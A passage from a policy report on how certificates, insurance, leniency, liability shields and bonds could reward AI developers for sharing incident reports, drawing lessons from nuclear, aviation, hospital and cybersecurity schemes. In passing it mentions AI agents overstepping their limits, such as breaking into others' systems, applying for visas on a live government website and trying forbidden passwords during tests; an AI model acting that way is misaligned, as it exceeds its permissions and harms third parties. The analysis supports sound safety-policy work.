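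It is unclear whether the framework has changed anyone's conduct, since a developer can complete the questionnaire by describing what it already does. Comparing a company's answers over several years would help answer this. A certifier could also check the published answers. For example, it could ask a company that says it shares vulnerabilities to produce the last five it shared.

### Government codes and national certificates

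A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agrees to report each serious incident to the authorities, including its timeline, the harm it caused, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective action. The company must provide updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also keep the records for at least five years.

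These reports contain much of what another developer would need, but they go to regulators. The AI Act already requires serious incident reports, so signing the code is only partly voluntary. The AI Safety Index gives Mistral credit for signing, although the institute found no public information about the company's incident reporting. Mistral may have sound procedures that it has not published.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closer to covering sharing among peers. It calls for a database of AI vulnerabilities and a system for developers, service providers and technical institutions to exchange information about risks and threats. The guidance is non-binding, and companies don't earn a certificate by following it. The same is true of Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, which includes incident reporting as one of its nine dimensions.

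National certificates appear to be further behind, because neither Cihon and colleagues nor Agarwal and Nene found one for sharing or reporting incidents. Some newer industry certificates are linked to insurance, which could give companies a stronger financial reason to take part.

### The schemes compared

Of the schemes in the table, only the EU code requires a company to send anyone a root-cause analysis. None gives specific credit for applying lessons from another company's incident.

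| Scheme | Sharing that earns credit | Weight given to incidents | Evidence | Effect on incident sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Publishing documents, signing commitments, making public statements and reporting incidents | About 1.7% of the overall score if reviewers weight indicators equally | Public documents, press reports and a survey, without independent verification | Little sign of one; new laws better explain the clearest improvement |
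| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Public disclosures about a flagship model | 2 of 100 indicators | Companies' reports and the researchers' own searches | Unknown; the 2024 edition prompted disclosures on other subjects |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A plan for telling users about incidents, and channels for outsiders to report harm | None separately; the company passes or fails as a whole | An outside audit, mostly hidden from the public | No good evidence of sharing with peers |
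| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Describing how the company shares incidents and best practices | No score | The company's own published answers | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | Detailed reports to regulators | No score; companies sign or decline | Incident reports and supporting records | Hard to separate from the effect of the AI Act |

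## What a certified organisation gains

None of these schemes offers a company much in return for describing its own failures. A new certificate would have to offer more, because sharing brings legal risk, embarrassment and extra work. But a larger reward also gives a careless company more reason to cheat.

### How large the reward should be

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when a costly credential can separate good candidates from bad ones. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Employers therefore pay 2 to workers with a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. An amount y of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. If employers require an amount between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find the extra pay worth the cost. If they require less than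 1, everybody qualifies, and if they require more than 2, nobody does, so in either case employers cannot use education to tell the workers apart.

The equivalent condition for a certificate is that the reward must be more than the certificate costs a candid company and less than it costs a careless one. Unlike the workers in Spence's model, who do not become more productive through education, a careless company can improve. If it builds a proper detection system and shares what it finds in order to earn the reward, the certificate has achieved its purpose, so the certifier only needs to deter companies that fake their candour.

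Suppose a certificate costs a candid company $3 million a year. A careless company would have to spend $9 million to earn it honestly, because it has more to build and more to admit. Or it could spend $1 million hiding incidents from the assessor. If caught, it gets no reward and loses another $10 million to fines and lost business. The table shows each company's average net gain in millions of dollars.

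| Reward | Candid company | Careless company that improves | Careless company that cheats, 40% chance of being caught | Careless company that cheats, 10% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −7 | −3.8 | −0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | −3 | −1.4 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 2.2 | 8.8 |

A reward of 2 is too small to attract anyone. With a 40% chance of being caught, a reward of 6 attracts only the candid company. At 9, cheating becomes worthwhile. At 12, the careless company does better by improving than by cheating, because cheating risks losing such a large reward.

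With a 10% chance of being caught, cheating is worthwhile at a reward of 6, and at a reward of 12 it is still far better than improving. A reward of 2.5 would be even worse. Only cheats would apply, because the candid company would lose 0.5 by applying and the cheat would gain 0.25. This is an extreme case of adverse selection, in which a weakly checked certificate tends to attract the organisations that deserve it least.

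If q is the chance of being caught and R the reward, cheating does not pay as long as

(1 − q)R < 1 + 10q.

In this example, the certifier has to catch more than about 15% of cheats before any reward can both attract the candid company and keep cheats out. The figures are invented, but in general a certifier can offer a large reward only if it checks well.

### Customers and public contracts

The simplest reward is more business. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, including adopters of ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Adopters were much more likely to survive than similar companies without the certificate, and the sales of those that survived grew faster. Customers may have preferred certified companies, but companies that expect to grow may also be more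 likely to seek certification.

ISO 9001 concerns the quality of what the customer is buying. A certificate for sharing is harder to sell, because much of the benefit goes to other developers and their customers. A hospital that buys a chatbot has good reason to want prompt notice when that chatbot fails, but less reason to pay extra to make a competing developer's chatbot safer. Private customers will therefore probably undervalue sharing, even if they trust the certificate.

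A government can consider the wider benefit when it spends money, and the United States has recently done so in biosecurity. A new presidential memorandum requires scientists with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to a November newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). To be eligible, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders for hazardous sequences and report suspicious orders to federal authorities. Reporting is therefore a condition of selling to a large group of customers. However, these reports cover what customers tried to do, much like AI companies' reports on misuse, and suppliers don't have to disclose their own mistakes.

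Public contracts can also be too valuable a reward for a certificate that is weakly checked. The Pentagon long allowed contractors to vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required controls. In November 2025 the Pentagon began adding a certification requirement to new contracts and planned to phase in outside assessments for many companies that handle sensitive information. A government that made an AI certificate a condition of bidding would need outside assessments from the start, since a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have reason to put a lot of effort into looking candid.

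### How nuclear operators grade and insure one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in the American nuclear industry, is the best working example of a body that combines grades, shared lessons and insurance. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recognised the problem in time to prevent damage. The lesson did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open there, operators made a similar mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

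The industry founded INPO that December, and every company that runs a commercial power reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other plants. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and examining how the plant handles problems. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

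INPO does not publish the grades, but it uses them to put pressure on the people in charge. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how chief executives learned one another's results at a private annual meeting. The head of a company with a poor grade had to face colleagues whose businesses that company was endangering. INPO could also go over a chief executive's head. In 1987 federal regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO sharply criticised the operating company's management, and the chief executive left soon afterwards.

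INPO also circulates what members learn from their incidents, which it calls operating experience:

1. A plant reports an event to INPO, including events that caused no damage.
2. INPO's analysts screen the report and look for similar events elsewhere.
3. If the event is important, INPO sends every member an account of its causes, with recommended actions.
4. At later evaluations, INPO's teams check whether each plant has acted on the recommendations.

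Current AI schemes lack the last step. A plant that files good reports but ignores everyone else's can expect criticism at its next evaluation, so members have less opportunity to free ride than in an ordinary sharing group.

INPO's grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Most of the industry's cover for plant damage and long shutdowns comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums, so a better-run plant can pay less. Members also have a direct interest in strict grading, because they share the losses from a badly run plant.

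The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, gives nuclear plant owners a further reason to care about one another's safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds the insurance of the plant responsible, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute too, up to roughly $158 million per reactor. A company that withholds a useful lesson may therefore have to help pay for an accident that the lesson could have prevented. Gordon and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for computer security, in which each member pays for the others' losses.

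American reactors became much more reliable in the two decades after INPO's founding, and emergency shutdowns became far less common. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and no American operators were outside INPO for comparison. The effect of premiums is equally hard to separate from that of pressure from other chief executives. INPO's evaluations also missed damage that had been developing for years at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

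### Insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies part of this model to AI agents. The company is an American start-up that launched in 2025 to offer certification and insurance together. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An outside auditor examines the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent fail. The certificate lasts a year, with further technical tests during that time. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and at what price.

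The standard's 2025 requirements included written plans for responding to security breaches, harmful outputs and costly false statements by an agent. Sharing lessons with other developers was not a central condition. A company might therefore earn cheaper insurance by handling its incidents well in private.

| | INPO and the nuclear mutual | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | The running of a whole plant | An AI agent and the controls around it |
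| Who learns from an incident | Every operator | Mainly the company, its customers and its insurer |
| Who pays for another company's accident | Partly the other operators | Not the other certificate holders, unless their premiums rise |
| Whether a company can stay out | Not in practice | Yes |
| Who can close a dangerous operation | A federal regulator | No equivalent regulator |

Who pays for claims matters most for sharing. A developer with an ordinary insurance policy gains little when its rival avoids an accident. If developers jointly owned their insurer, each would save money when a shared report prevented a claim against another. Joint ownership would be hard to arrange in AI, because a small company would not want to underwrite the risks of a much larger one. An ordinary insurer could achieve some of the same sharing by collecting the causes of claims, removing names and sending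 the lessons to everyone it covers. But it might prefer to keep that information to itself, because it helps the insurer set prices better than its competitors.

Discounts may also be too small. If a certificate reduces a company's $1 million premium by 20%, the company saves $200,000, much less than the $3 million the certificate cost a candid company in the earlier example. Access to insurance could be worth much more than a discount. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose ordinary policy no longer covers its AI may need a certificate to find cover elsewhere, particularly if its customers insist on it.

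Insurance can also discourage disclosure. Liability policies commonly forbid customers from accepting obligations or admitting fault without the insurer's consent, because an admission may make a claim harder to defend. A policy linked to certification for sharing incidents would have to state that customers can describe an incident's causes to other developers without losing cover.

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests caution too. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan, 2021) concluded that insurance had so far done little to improve companies' security. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and competition for customers made it hard to require them. AI insurers have even less history to draw on. An INPO grade is based on decades of experience with a few similar kinds of reactor, whereas an AI agent may change several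 times during one policy.

American AI companies may soon have the chance to build a body closer to INPO. In October 2026 the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's head may let AI companies regulate themselves through a body that would set safety and security standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argues that self-regulation can work in AI, but that safety and public trust will also require government involvement. INPO's history supports this, since Peach Bottom's managers faced a regulator that could close the plant as well as critics in their own industry.

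### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Regulators can reward candour by reducing penalties or inspecting a company less often. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties in this way since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that discovers a violation generally has 21 days to report it and 60 days to correct it. If the company also meets the policy's other conditions, the EPA reduces the punitive part of the fine by 75%, or waives it entirely if the company found the violation through an audit or a system for checking compliance. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

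In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) studied companies that reported their own violations. Regulators then directed less enforcement effort at these companies, treating a voluntary report as a sign that the company was policing itself. The companies seem to have deserved this, because their compliance and environmental performance improved. The result is encouraging for certification because it suggests that willingness to report failures can identify companies that also correct them. But companies chose whether to report, so reporting may not have caused the improvement. For example, a new manager who was already improving a plant might also have decided to report its past violations.

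Two other studies of the Audit Policy show its limits. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and were often failures to keep or file records. Leniency can therefore produce many confessions without revealing the most serious problems. The EPA's exclusion of serious harm makes sense for law enforcement, but an AI scheme with the same exclusion would not reward organisations for sharing the incidents that are hardest to disclose.

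The American AI laws give regulators less to offer. A penalty waiver is worth roughly the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator would otherwise have found the violation. If California had a 10% chance of discovering that a large developer had failed to report a critical safety incident, waiving the maximum fine of $1 million would be worth $100,000 on average. Most near misses break no reporting rule, so there is no fine to waive. Lighter inspection is also worth little to a company that nobody inspects regularly. Illinois has more to offer, because it will require independent audits. If it accepted a certifier's work as part of the required audit, a certified company would not pay for the same examination twice.

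An incident may also break other laws, and a promise of leniency about those could be worth more. But developers don't know how much legal trouble they face. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether American computer-crime law, consumer-protection rules or new legislation could hold a developer responsible when its agent breaks into somebody else's system. Protection from existing law could be worth a great deal if courts take a strict view, or nothing if that law does not make the developer liable.

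### The White House offer of November 2026

The White House task force began by saying in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer notes. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

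According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the task force also met on 12 November to discuss how critical infrastructure companies, such as banks and energy suppliers, could describe attacks and vulnerabilities without fearing legal consequences. The task force then urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they voluntarily reported cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America. It also asked for clearer reporting rules with less duplication.

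The White House followed this with a memo to agencies on 7 December. *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026) reports that the memo told agencies to review their policies immediately and encourage companies to share information with the government and one another. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), the memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported.

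This is the nearest thing to an official American reward for voluntarily sharing AI-related incidents, but it is unclear who would receive it. Newsroom America and Reuters describe help for companies that suffer attacks, but LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) reports that the task force wants regulators to be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out attacks. A bank that reported a break-in by an AI agent would probably qualify. The agent's developer might not, although it would usually know more about why the agent broke in.

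The length of the offer is also uncertain. The November advice called for at least 12 months of flexibility, while Stan describes the memo as giving agencies 12 months to encourage sharing. Neither would reassure a company that expects an investigation two years after an incident. Even if federal agencies relaxed their own enforcement, an injured customer could still sue under state law. The offer therefore leaves in place much of the liability that McGregor thinks keeps developers silent.

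The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection when they exchange information about cyber threats. Reuters reported in November that the law would expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies could lose this protection just as agencies are starting to design a new one.

### Protection from lawsuits

Lawmakers could also offer certified companies protection from private lawsuits. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was the first of several bills based on this idea. Under its original version, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to set AI safety standards and certify developers' models and applications that met them. If a certified system later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court. The attorney general could withdraw approval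 from an organisation that failed in its duties. Later versions of the idea call these private bodies independent verification organisations.

Supporters argue that courts judge new technology slowly and unpredictably. A jury may have to decide years later whether a developer took reasonable care, using standards that nobody had written down at the time. A specialist organisation could set those standards in advance and revise them as models changed. Developers would have a strong reason to join, and the state would not need to hire enough experts to write every rule itself.

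Critics of such protection object that if a certificate defeats a valid claim, the injured person bears a cost that the developer would otherwise have covered. The developer also has less reason to take precautions beyond those the certifier requires. Because developers would choose among competing verification organisations, a certifier might attract customers by being less strict.

A further problem, which follows from Spence's condition, is that protection from lawsuits is worth most to the companies that expect to lose the most lawsuits. Suppose that a careful developer expects to pay $4 million a year in claims and a careless one $20 million. A certificate that halved these costs would be worth $2 million to the careful developer and $10 million to the careless one. With the costs in the earlier table, the careful developer would lose $1 million by applying. The careless one would gain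 $1 million by improving. If it had only a 10% chance of being caught, it would gain $7 million by cheating. The reward would attract the wrong company unless the certifier checked very well.

A narrower protection avoids much of this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safe harbour for liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who meet stated conditions. The developer would still be responsible for the harm its system caused, but it would be no worse off for having told others about it. Lawmakers could achieve something similar with an evidentiary privilege, which keeps a report from being used as evidence in court. This would remove a deterrent to sharing without giving a dangerous company a larger reward.

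The case for a broad shield may also weaken as outside checks become normal. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the White House task force and AI company leaders agreed on 3 December 2026 that developers should hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement is not binding, but if developers hire auditors without a shield, lawmakers would get less in return for granting one.

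### A refundable bond

All these rewards require a customer, insurer, regulator or accident victim to give something up. Kolt and colleagues suggest using developers' own money instead. Developers would commit in advance to a reporting scheme and pay a deposit before joining. The scheme would return the deposit in stages, as long as they took part in good faith.

In the earlier example of five firms, releasing a report costs a firm 5 and gives each of the others a benefit of 2. Each firm might deposit 30 and get back 6 a year for five years. A firm that withheld its report would save 5 but lose a refund of 6, so sharing would leave it better off by 1. If all five shared, each would gain 3 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up the deposit would cost each firm about 4 in total, while five years of sharing would be worth about 13.

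The bond fits Spence's condition well because an honest firm loses only the interest on its deposit, while a dishonest one loses the deposit. But the bond doesn't give a firm a reason to join. If outsiders could read the reports, a firm could stay out, keep its money and still gain 8 a year from the other four. Kolt and colleagues would prevent this by sharing the reports only with contributors, government bodies and independent experts.

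The proposal does not say how large the deposit should be or who would judge good faith. The deposit becomes a weaker incentive as it shrinks each year, and by the fifth year in the example a firm has only 6 left to lose. Even the full deposit of 30 would not persuade a firm to report a fatal failure if the report would cost it 100. The scheme could require firms to top up their deposits each year and set larger deposits for larger firms. It should also send forfeited money to someone other than the certifier, which would otherwise profit from finding fault.

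A bond would suit the largest developers best. For a start-up, even a modest deposit might mean hiring one fewer engineer. The deposit could be a share of revenue, although a very small deposit would give the company little reason to report anything embarrassing.

### Whether near misses should be voluntary

Because the right reward is hard to set, lawmakers could instead require companies to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum opposes this, arguing that a broad duty would make serious reports harder to spot and discourage voluntary ones. The argument for a duty is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to respond to a reward, and that lessons that could prevent deaths should be shared whether or not a company values a certificate.

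Other industries show that such a duty is workable. Since 2015, European Union law has required aviation staff and organisations to report certain events that endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt, and has encouraged them to report other events voluntarily. British employers must report listed "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of a crane, whether or not anyone was injured. American nuclear plants must report many abnormal events to their regulator, and INPO's sharing system operates in addition to that duty.

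In each case, lawmakers or regulators listed events specific enough for people to recognise. That is harder in AI, where a near miss may be anything from an agent trying a forbidden password to a test environment that someone left open. The Forum is right that a duty to report every warning sign would produce a lot of noise, but this objection applies more to a vague duty than to a specific one. A law could cover a few recognisable events, such as an agent reaching a live outside system during a test, without covering every blocked attempt.

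A legal duty to report needs checking as much as a reward does. The company may be the only one that knows a near miss happened, and a fine it is unlikely to pay will not deter it much. The duty may even make managers less willing to look for near misses. Kolt and colleagues fear that some developers would likewise be less willing to run safety tests if they had to disclose the results. A certificate can reward the detection work that makes a duty enforceable. It can also reward a full explanation of the causes and proof that the problem was fixed, which are difficult to define in law.

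It therefore makes most sense for the law to require brief reports of a few serious, easily recognised near misses, and for certification to reward companies for sharing the others and for explaining all of them well. As lawmakers learn which near misses matter most, they could require reports of those too, and the certifier could then stop giving credit for merely reporting them.

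## Keeping reports confidential while the certificate is public

A good incident report records a company's mistakes, so the company will want to control who reads it. But customers who rely on a certificate want evidence that the company admits its mistakes, and the reports are the best evidence. A certificate meant to win customers has to be public, whereas INPO can keep even its grades private because the people it needs to influence see them anyway.

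A scheme can keep the reports secret but publish information about them. How much outsiders can learn depends on how the scheme protects the reports.

### Five ways to protect a report

Removing names is the simplest protection. An editor deletes the names of the company, its staff and its customers, along with any dates or technical details that would identify them. Outsiders can still learn what went wrong and how to prevent it, but not whose system it was. This works well when a report could have come from thousands of people. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, and a rival's engineers could probably work out whose agent had applied for visas on a live government website. Deleting enough to prevent this might also remove the details that others need to learn from the incident.

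A trusted third party can hold the full report and pass on an edited version. It can ask the author questions, which is impossible with an anonymous report, and it can publicly confirm that a named company contributed. Outsiders still have to rely on the third party's account of what the reports contain. Hackers and plaintiffs' lawyers will also want its files. A court can order the third party to hand over a report even if it promised confidentiality, so it needs either legal protection or a policy of not keeping names.

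An evidentiary privilege provides that legal protection. Only a legislature or the courts can create one; companies cannot do it by agreement. A privilege for safety reports normally covers the company's analysis of an incident but not the underlying facts. Someone injured by an AI agent could still demand the agent's logs and question the engineers under oath, but could not read the company's account of its mistakes. The injured person might have to pay an expert to work out what the company already knew. A company could also abuse the privilege by labelling ordinary records as analysis.

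Limits on use let someone read a report but restrict what they can do with it. For example, a regulator might be allowed to warn other companies but not to fine the report's author, and a competitor might be allowed to fix its own systems but not to tell the author's customers about the incident. Outsiders can learn anything the recipient is allowed to publish. These limits are hard to enforce because a regulator who has read about a violation knows where to look for independent evidence of it.

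Rivals that share information also need safeguards against breaking competition law. A scheme can limit discussion to a written list of subjects, have a lawyer attend meetings, and combine data before anyone sees it. American antitrust agencies used to tell health care providers that they could generally exchange prices and costs through a third party if the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, partly because modern software can infer a lot from old or combined data. These safeguards mainly exclude commercial plans, so outsiders lose little from them.

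### Aviation's reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and an air traffic controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) notes that a United crew had misunderstood the same thing six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no way to warn other airlines.

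The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to somebody else. That August NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, agreed to receive the reports, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how it works:

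1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form. A strip on the form carries the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff screen the report. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, NASA can use the strip to contact the author with questions. It then stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy.
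4. NASA deletes everything else that might identify the author or anyone in the report.
5. It passes urgent warnings to the FAA and others who need them, and publishes periodic findings for everyone.

The author gets two kinds of protection. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report, or use it or anything derived from it to take action against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA may still learn of the same violation from another source, such as a controller. In that case it can record the violation, but it will not fine the author or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

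- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the author in violation during the previous five years;
- the author can prove that they sent a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip gives the author the proof of filing needed to avoid a penalty, so NASA doesn't need to keep a record of who wrote the report.

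People in aviation evidently trust the arrangement. The system received its millionth report in March 2012 and was taking in more than 60,000 a year, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2012). By May 2017 the total had passed 1.3 million (NASA, 2017). The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Linda Connell, the programme's director in 2012, said the reports led to the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. This doesn't show what share of mistakes pilots report, because NASA hears only from those who volunteer.

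An AI certifier could not copy the system unchanged, because NASA removes company names too. An airline whose staff report candidly therefore gets no public credit for it. A body that received AI incident reports could adapt the strip by returning a dated receipt for each report it accepted, which the company could show to a certifier. The certifier would know, without reading the report, that the company had reported something on a certain day, but not whether the report was candid.

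### Hospitals: private analysis, public credentials

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, has had a policy since the 1990s on "sentinel events", which lead to a patient's death, permanent harm or severe harm. A hospital has 45 business days from learning of one to find the root cause and draw up a plan to prevent a recurrence. The Joint Commission encourages hospitals to report these events but does not require them to. If it learns of an event from another source, such as the patient's family, it asks to see the analysis, and a hospital that has not done one puts its accreditation at risk.

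A hospital that fears lawsuits can show its analysis to a reviewer without leaving a copy. The public can find out whether the hospital is accredited but cannot read the analysis. So the Joint Commission uses a public credential to demand a thorough private investigation. But it cautions that the events reported to it are only a small proportion of the total.

Congress added legal protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The act lets hospitals send reports and analyses to a patient safety organisation, a specialist body on a federal list. ASHRM's *Patient Safety Tip Sheet* (2021), written for health care risk managers, explains that this material is then confidential and privileged nationwide if it qualifies as "patient safety work product". Medical records, bills and other original records do not qualify, so an injured patient can still obtain them.

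The act also bars accrediting bodies from forcing a hospital to reveal what it told its patient safety organisation, though the hospital may choose to share it. Lawmakers who copied this rule for AI would need to exempt certifiers of information sharing, who could hardly assess applicants that were free to withhold their reports.

More than half of hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable, according to the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, 2019). But the inspector general's later review, *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (HHS OIG, 2025), concluded that the programme had fallen short of its national aims. Hospitals defined harm so differently that their data was hard to combine, and some were still reluctant to share because they did not know how far the legal protection went.

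Their doubts have some basis. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that the act did not protect reports that hospitals had to make or keep under state law. AI developers could face a similar problem if they also used a voluntary analysis as the supporting record for a report that California requires. They would be safer writing the analysis and the record as separate documents.

The nearest thing to a public reward for reporting comes from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospitals. It asks how a hospital responds to "never events", errors so serious that they should never happen, such as operating on the wrong patient. To earn full credit, the hospital needs a policy containing nine actions, including apologising to the patient, waiving the costs, analysing the root cause and reporting the event to an external agency. The agency may keep the report private, so a hospital can earn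 public credit for a confidential report.

However, Leapfrog gives credit for having the policy, not for following it. Even so, about a quarter of the more than 2,000 hospitals that answered its 2018 survey fell short of the full standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *25% of hospitals don’t respond properly to never events, Leapfrog says*. In 2026 Leapfrog added a Full Transparency Badge for facilities that complete every section of their survey (Medical Economics, 2026). Leapfrog has less influence over hospitals that don't answer the survey. It stopped grading them after a court ruling, which it is appealing, and this left 450 hospitals without a grade (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

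Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, has proposed a measure similar to Leapfrog's. Press Ganey, a company that runs a patient safety organisation, quotes a draft in which hospitals would attest that they report serious events, near misses and their precursors to such an organisation. The attestation would cover what a hospital does, not just what its policy requires, but it would still be self-reported.

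Neither privilege nor public credit has led hospitals to report most of the harm they cause. For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, investigators searched hospitals' own systems for harm events they had already found among Medicare patients, and about half were missing. That share had fallen from 86% in 2012, as TechTarget notes. But hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, and they had investigated only 17 of the 48 recorded events with enough information, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

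HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* followed 94 of the recorded events and found that hospitals reported 12 of them, or 13%, to outside bodies. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the events, and they reported 5 of those. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. If hospitals had recorded only half of all harm events, they reported roughly 6% of the total to outside bodies.

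The sample is small, but it suggests that confidentiality solves only part of the problem. Staff often did not think of an event as harm or were not expected to record it, and confidentiality does not change either. If an AI developer's engineers regard an agent's odd behaviour as an ordinary bug, the developer will not report it, even if reports are privileged.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

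American protection for sharing among companies is broadest in computer security. The 2015 act covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack or a weakness, and "defensive measures" against them. A company can share these with the government or other companies after removing personal information unrelated to the threat.

| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
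| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss a claim against a company for sharing or receiving the information | The victim of an attack can still sue over the attack itself |
| Competition law | Companies may exchange the information and help one another | They may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Public records | The government must withhold the information from people who request it | Agencies can pass it to one another |
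| Existing privileges | Sharing with the government does not waive them | The company needs to have a privilege already |
| Regulation | Agencies may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | It can inform new cybersecurity rules |

These rules appear in the U.S. Code, which also lets the government use shared information to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including offences under the main federal law against computer hacking. A developer that shared details of a break-in by its own agent could not be sure that prosecutors would never use those details.

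It is also unclear how much of the information about an AI incident the act covers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI. A web address that an agent attacked might count as an indicator. An explanation of how the agent's training made it too persistent probably would not, although other developers might learn more from it.

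U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* states that nothing in the act allows a federal agency to make a contract or grant depend on whether a company provides indicators. If the certificate required companies to share such indicators, an agency that wanted to buy only from certified companies would therefore need authority from another law.

The best data on how much companies use the act come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal service that passes indicators between computers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed the service in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

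| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and measures shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 |

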